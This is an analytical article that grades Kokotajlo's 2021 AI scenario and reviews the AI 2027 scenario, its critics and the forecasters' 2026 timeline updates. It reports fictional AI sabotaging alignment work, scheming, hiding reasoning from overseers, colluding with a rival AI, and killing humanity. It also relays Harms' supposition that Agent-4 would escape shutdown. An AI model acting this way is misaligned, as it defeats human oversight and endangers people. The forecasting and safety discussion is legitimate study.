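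Kokotajlo rates his passage on how chatbots talk about themselves "partly right, partly wrong". Companies did begin by having chatbots deny having feelings, and some have since moved away from that. Anthropic wrote a long constitution describing the character it wants Claude to have. OpenAI, as he sees it, presents its model more as a tool. But he had expected competition for users to produce chatbots that complain of pain and injustice, and he now thinks he gave market forces too much weight. Collier argued that the makers of Claude and Grok chose their chatbots' personalities mostly out of conviction. The closest real event she could think of was "spiralism" in the summer of 2025, when some chatbots and their users developed a shared mystical way of talking, but she thought it did not quite fit. Kokotajlo saw it as one example of what he had described, though he took less credit for how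 it spread because he had not foreseen that users' posts would end up in training data and reinforce the talk.

### How much credit the record deserves

Many of the claims are too vague to grade firmly. Kokotajlo said his chip predictions were not quantitative enough to judge how wrong they were. In 2022 he and a commenter disagreed about whether GPT-3 was "obsolete", and he defended the word by arguing that nobody had much reason to use the original version any more. Other claims combine several predictions, such as a sentence about 2023 that covers the largest models' size, cost, training time and share of the world's chips. A single grade for that sentence would hide which parts were right. AI 2027 contains more numbers, which allowed Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, to measure how fast events were moving relative to the scenario.

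A score of 54% also means little without a comparison to other forecasters. Most experts did badly over the same period; the blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most of them. After Kokotajlo's graded years, the pattern continued. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. When progress outpaces most forecasts, anyone who expects a lot from AI will get some predictions right.

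Optimism alone doesn't explain the accuracy of Kokotajlo's story, because a mere enthusiast would have left out most of the problems it predicted. The LessWrong writer Thane Ruthenis (2025) observed that the story also foresaw what language models would be bad at. It describes apps that don't quite work, models that struggle with long tasks and original ideas, and alarming demonstrations that people dismiss because models can be made to say anything.

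Ruthenis asked whether the best-informed people of 2021 would have found the story a slightly boring default. He could not have written it then, but he had barely known how the technology worked. Kokotajlo more or less agreed that they would have, and remembered acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic telling him that it seemed "about right". He did not think this counted against him, since in his experience people make unusually good predictions by watching the right things while nobody else does and then extrapolating in a fairly basic way. This is persuasive about 2021, but it is a weaker reason to expect him to beat other forecasters now, when far more people are watching the same things.

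Kokotajlo's own test, set in the original post, was a challenge to produce an equally detailed story from 2021 that turned out more accurate. The closest thing to an entry may be a set of forecasts that Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, left in the comments. He predicted, among other things, that Musk would rejoin "the fight to build safe advanced AI" in 2023. Musk launched xAI that July, as TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* recounts, and Hendrycks became its safety adviser, which he had not foreseen. Kokotajlo's 2023 chapter has no similar prediction. But a detailed story is harder to get right than a few good one-line forecasts, because one early mistake can spoil everything after it.

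So the challenge seems to be unmet, largely because of a lack of entrants. A better test would have been to ask Kokotajlo's acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2021, to put a probability on each of the 35 claims. Their answers would have shown which claims were new to people in the field, but it is too late to collect them because those people now know what happened.

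## AI 2027 as the continuation, and its record so far

When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025, its members presented it as the continuation of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". On LessWrong, Kokotajlo joked that he had "chickened out" the first time and said he was back, now with a team. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo had founded the organisation "to produce the promised sequel". On the *AI 2027* website, the team names "previous forecasting successes" as one basis for the new scenario. They credit the 2021 scenario with predicting chain of thought, longer thinking before answers, chip export controls and $100 million training runs, but concede that it also got many things wrong.

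However, AI 2027 starts from the real world of mid-2025 instead of continuing the 2021 scenario's story. That scenario ends with an internet split into four territories and chatbots that complain about their situation, neither of which existed in mid-2025. AI 2027 can therefore show what Kokotajlo later thought an AI takeover would look like, but not what would have followed from the world he imagined in 2021.

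### A team and two endings

Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 scenario alone. His co-authors on AI 2027 included Lifland, who ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's leaderboard; Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who knew AI hardware. Alexander rewrote the text to make it more entertaining. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play companies and governments in a crisis, and collected comments from more than 100 people. It also published research supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. Alexander complained in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that many readers had missed these supplements, which in his view turned a "cool story" into a serious contribution to the debate.

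The team otherwise used the method from 2021. Once it had reached an ending, it threw everything away and started again. This produced the "race" ending, in which AI kills nearly everyone. The team then took several attempts to write a more hopeful "slowdown" branch from roughly the same premises.

For the second branch, the team broke Kokotajlo's old rule against picking the ending first. They asked what would most likely leave humans in control and worked towards that. They are open about this and don't recommend either branch as a plan.

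### From a superhuman coder to extinction

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AIs mainly to speed up its own AI research. AI 2027 measures the speedup as a multiplier on algorithmic progress, the discovery of better training methods. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, so a week of research with AI achieves what would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier reaches three by January 2027, and Chinese spies steal the model responsible in February.

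In March 2027 OpenBrain gets a superhuman coder, an AI that does any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, faster and more cheaply. The company runs 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Research goes only four times faster, because experiments still need scarce computing power and coding is only part of the work. The model, Agent-3, no longer writes out its reasoning in English but passes long lists of numbers from one step to the next. These lists carry far more information than words, but people can't read them. By June research is going ten times faster, and most of OpenBrain's human researchers have nothing useful to add.

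Agent-4 arrives in September, and each copy is better at AI research than any human. Its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks. Honesty counted for less, and the trainers could check it only in a narrow range of cases. Agent-4 therefore pursues research and influence for their own sake and treats its instructions as an annoying constraint. It plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when random noise disrupts its workings, which leads the company to suspect that it has been sabotaging them. In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

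In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4, and Agent-5 wins people's trust by being extremely useful and good at office politics. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month when humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. In 2028 Agent-5 secretly makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and both use the fear of war to get robot factories built. In 2029 the two countries replace their AIs with a joint one, Consensus-1, which they wrongly believe will serve everybody. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases biological weapons in major cities, and drones kill the survivors.

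The takeoff itself takes nine months:

| Milestone | Date in the race ending | Research multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 |

For each step, the team estimated how long human researchers would need without AI, then shortened the estimate to account for AI's help. At multipliers between 25 and 250, the three months from August to November represent about 6 to 63 years of human work. If the multipliers were a tenth as large, the same step would take two and a half years. The speed of the takeoff therefore depends heavily on multipliers that nobody had been able to measure when the team chose them.

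These dates are closer to the 2027 draft than they first appear. AI 2027 puts the killing in 2030, but by then humans have been powerless for more than two years. If "takeover" means the point of no return, both stories put it in 2027. They differ more about what follows, with AI 2027 allowing more time for construction. Its rings of satellites surround the sun by 2035, compared with 2028 or 2029 for the older story's Dyson swarms. The agreement on 2027 is not independent confirmation, since Kokotajlo worked on both stories.

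In the slowdown ending, the United States merges its leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers. The researchers return to AIs that reason in readable text, catch misalignment as it appears, and eventually build a superintelligence loyal to the small committee in charge. The American AI then makes a deal with a weaker, misaligned Chinese one, giving it resources in deep space. The result is prosperity, but only because the committee's members choose to use their power fairly well.

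### Why the title says 2027

Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was already 2028 when AI 2027 came out. According to Alexander, it had moved from 2027 while the team was writing. The team kept the earlier year because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, the most likely year, and because changing everything would have been annoying. The other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

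A made-up example shows how the mode and median can differ. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, and spreads the rest over later decades. The mode is 2027, but the total passes 50% only in 2029. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) why the median in such forecasts tends to fall later than the mode. Wars, tariffs, scandals and new laws can delay AI by far more than a lucky breakthrough can speed it up. Each of these is unlikely, so a story made of the most plausible next steps leaves most of them out and has too few setbacks. He predicted that people would later call AI 2027 too fast for this reason.

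In November 2025 the AI 2027 team added a note to the site explaining that 2027 had been its modal year and that its medians were somewhat later. The distinction is sound, but a title containing a year was always going to look like a prediction of that year.

### Whether the 2021 record supports the ending

Collier, who found parts of AI 2027 implausible, asked Kokotajlo how much his success with the 2021 scenario should make her trust it. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he replied. AI 2027 was arguably easier to get right because its forecast extended fewer years ahead. But it had to cover more technological transitions, and he agreed that each additional speculation makes a story less probable.

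Even the first half of this answer is a little generous. AI 2027 covers less than three years if you count only up to superintelligence, but its race ending runs to mid-2030, more than five years after publication and about as far ahead as the 2021 scenario extended.

Kokotajlo had overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories, and the race ending of AI 2027 again relies on fast construction, with factories producing a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. AI 2027 justifies this pace by having superintelligent AI run the construction. It compares the effort to the conversion of industry in the Second World War and points out that a modern car factory already makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. AI 2027 is more careful about persuasion, his other large miss, and says the story would still work if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate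 lobbyist.

AI 2027 describes its chapters up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, and says that progress in 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster than it depicts. It compares guessing a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. The 2021 scenario didn't have to predict what a superhuman AI would do, so its record supports the early chapters of AI 2027 far better than the ending.

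Harms thought the race ending was the only realistic one. In his MIRI essay he said the slowdown ending was full of "wildly optimistic miracles". He doubted that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously, because leaders used to managing people would more naturally ask for better oversight. He expected that if one country stopped, the other would overtake it, and that if both stopped, enthusiasts would move their models elsewhere. He also thought Agent-4 would have read AI 2027, seen that the committee might shut it down, and escaped from its data centres beforehand. If he is right, the committee's vote, which decides between the two endings, would matter much less. But Harms shares most of the team's assumptions about AI, so he was not really testing whether the race ending follows from them.

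Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raised a more basic objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He set aside the timelines and questioned whether the AI could kill everyone in 2030. He argued that in the scenario one AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were, although medicine in the same world has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029.

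His main example is the biological attack. He estimated that better air filtering and ultraviolet light could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, instant detection of infections threefold, and stronger immune systems by half as much again. Together that is a factor of 18, enough in his view to stop even measles from spreading. Constant scanning for unknown viruses would make a silent release hard to hide. He made similar arguments about the other routes:

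- With hacking, he expects defenders to win in the end, because developers with equally good AI can find the bugs before they release the software.
- With persuasion, people could have an AI of their own to analyse what the stronger one tells them.

None of this has to work perfectly, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack that has a good chance of partly failing.

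Buterin's argument works well against a sudden attack on a world that still has independent defenders, but in the race ending there are none by 2030. The Chinese AI has merged with the American one, and people take the merged AI's advice on nearly everything, presumably including whether to install virus sensors. Buterin made his case conditional on local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control, and accepted that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead. He therefore disagrees with the scenario mainly about whether other people's AIs would fall so far behind in 2027 and 2028. He concluded that building a single dominant AI and hoping it is aligned may itself be the dangerous choice.

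### Behind schedule until the autumn of 2026

Lifland and Kokotajlo made the first systematic check in February 2026, when they graded the predictions for 2025. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but the measurable ones were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue did exceed the prediction slightly, reaching about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

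At 65% of the story's pace, the takeoff that fills 2027 in the story would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The two expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July they added that newer data suggested a pace of about 75%.

The forecasters graded their own work, a common weakness, and some results depended on which version of the forecast they used for comparison. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task the model can complete reliably, based on how long a skilled person would need. Time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the team's forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team originally published, which contained an error.

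Over the next few months the forecasts moved closer again. They concerned an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The medians were:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

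*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mostly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo now thought they were doubling every four months rather than every five and a half. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. At his new doubling time, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

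In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put reality at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They also introduced a simpler way to forecast coding automation, based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolated the part above 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20:

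months needed = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

That gives May 2028, half a year later than his overall median. The inputs were uncertain. Anthropic's staff had reported an average uplift of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, a range METR itself thought too low. Lifland was very uncertain about the date, giving a 10% chance that the milestone would come after October 2070.

### The November update

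On 10 November 2026, the team changed its mind much more sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, based the change largely on a new METR report. By their account, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The team converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, a level it placed five months ahead of AI 2027. (The figure covers all AI progress, including the part that comes from more computing power, so it is not directly comparable with the story's multipliers, which cover algorithms only.)

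The result surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even under Kokotajlo's model, a speed-up of this size by November had less than a 4% chance. Until the result, he had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. This means an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Now everyone who wrote the update thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

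AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of schedule, but the scenario's dozens of predictions, which included benchmark scores and company valuations, were still running late on the whole in August. Acceleration matters most to the plot because everything after March 2027 depends on it. It was one of the measures that Lifland and Kokotajlo had found behind schedule in February.

The argument is weak because it relies heavily on one estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and if AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, its contribution could be anywhere from about 1.2-fold to 2.5-fold. At the low end, the scenario would hardly look early. Lifland and colleagues used other methods to estimate dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for the superhuman AI researcher, but several of these methods used Anthropic's reports about its own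 work, so they are not fully independent. The team published quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and it could not say with confidence why its earlier model had failed.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, on 27 November. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They disagreed mainly about the "software-only singularity", the idea that better AIs find ways to get more out of a fixed stock of chips and data, which produces still better AIs, and that this loop continues through many orders of magnitude before it runs out. Erdil didn't think the evidence justified much confidence in this idea.

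METR's estimate suggests that the loop has started, but it does not settle this. A 1.7-fold speed-up is far below the multipliers of 250 and 2,000 in AI 2027, and shortages of computing power could stop the growth well before it reaches them. Erdil's position is still not very comforting. Patel found that the two agreed on far more than he had expected, including that either probability is high enough to require a serious plan.

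Kokotajlo was also more cautious than the race ending might suggest, saying he did not expect everyone to be dead within a couple of years. He thought misaligned AIs would probably be in control by then unless there was a substantial slowdown, and he called the full automation of AI research in 2027 slightly more likely than not. Erdil's median estimate for when all work would be automated was 2040. He predicted that AIs in 2027 would be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
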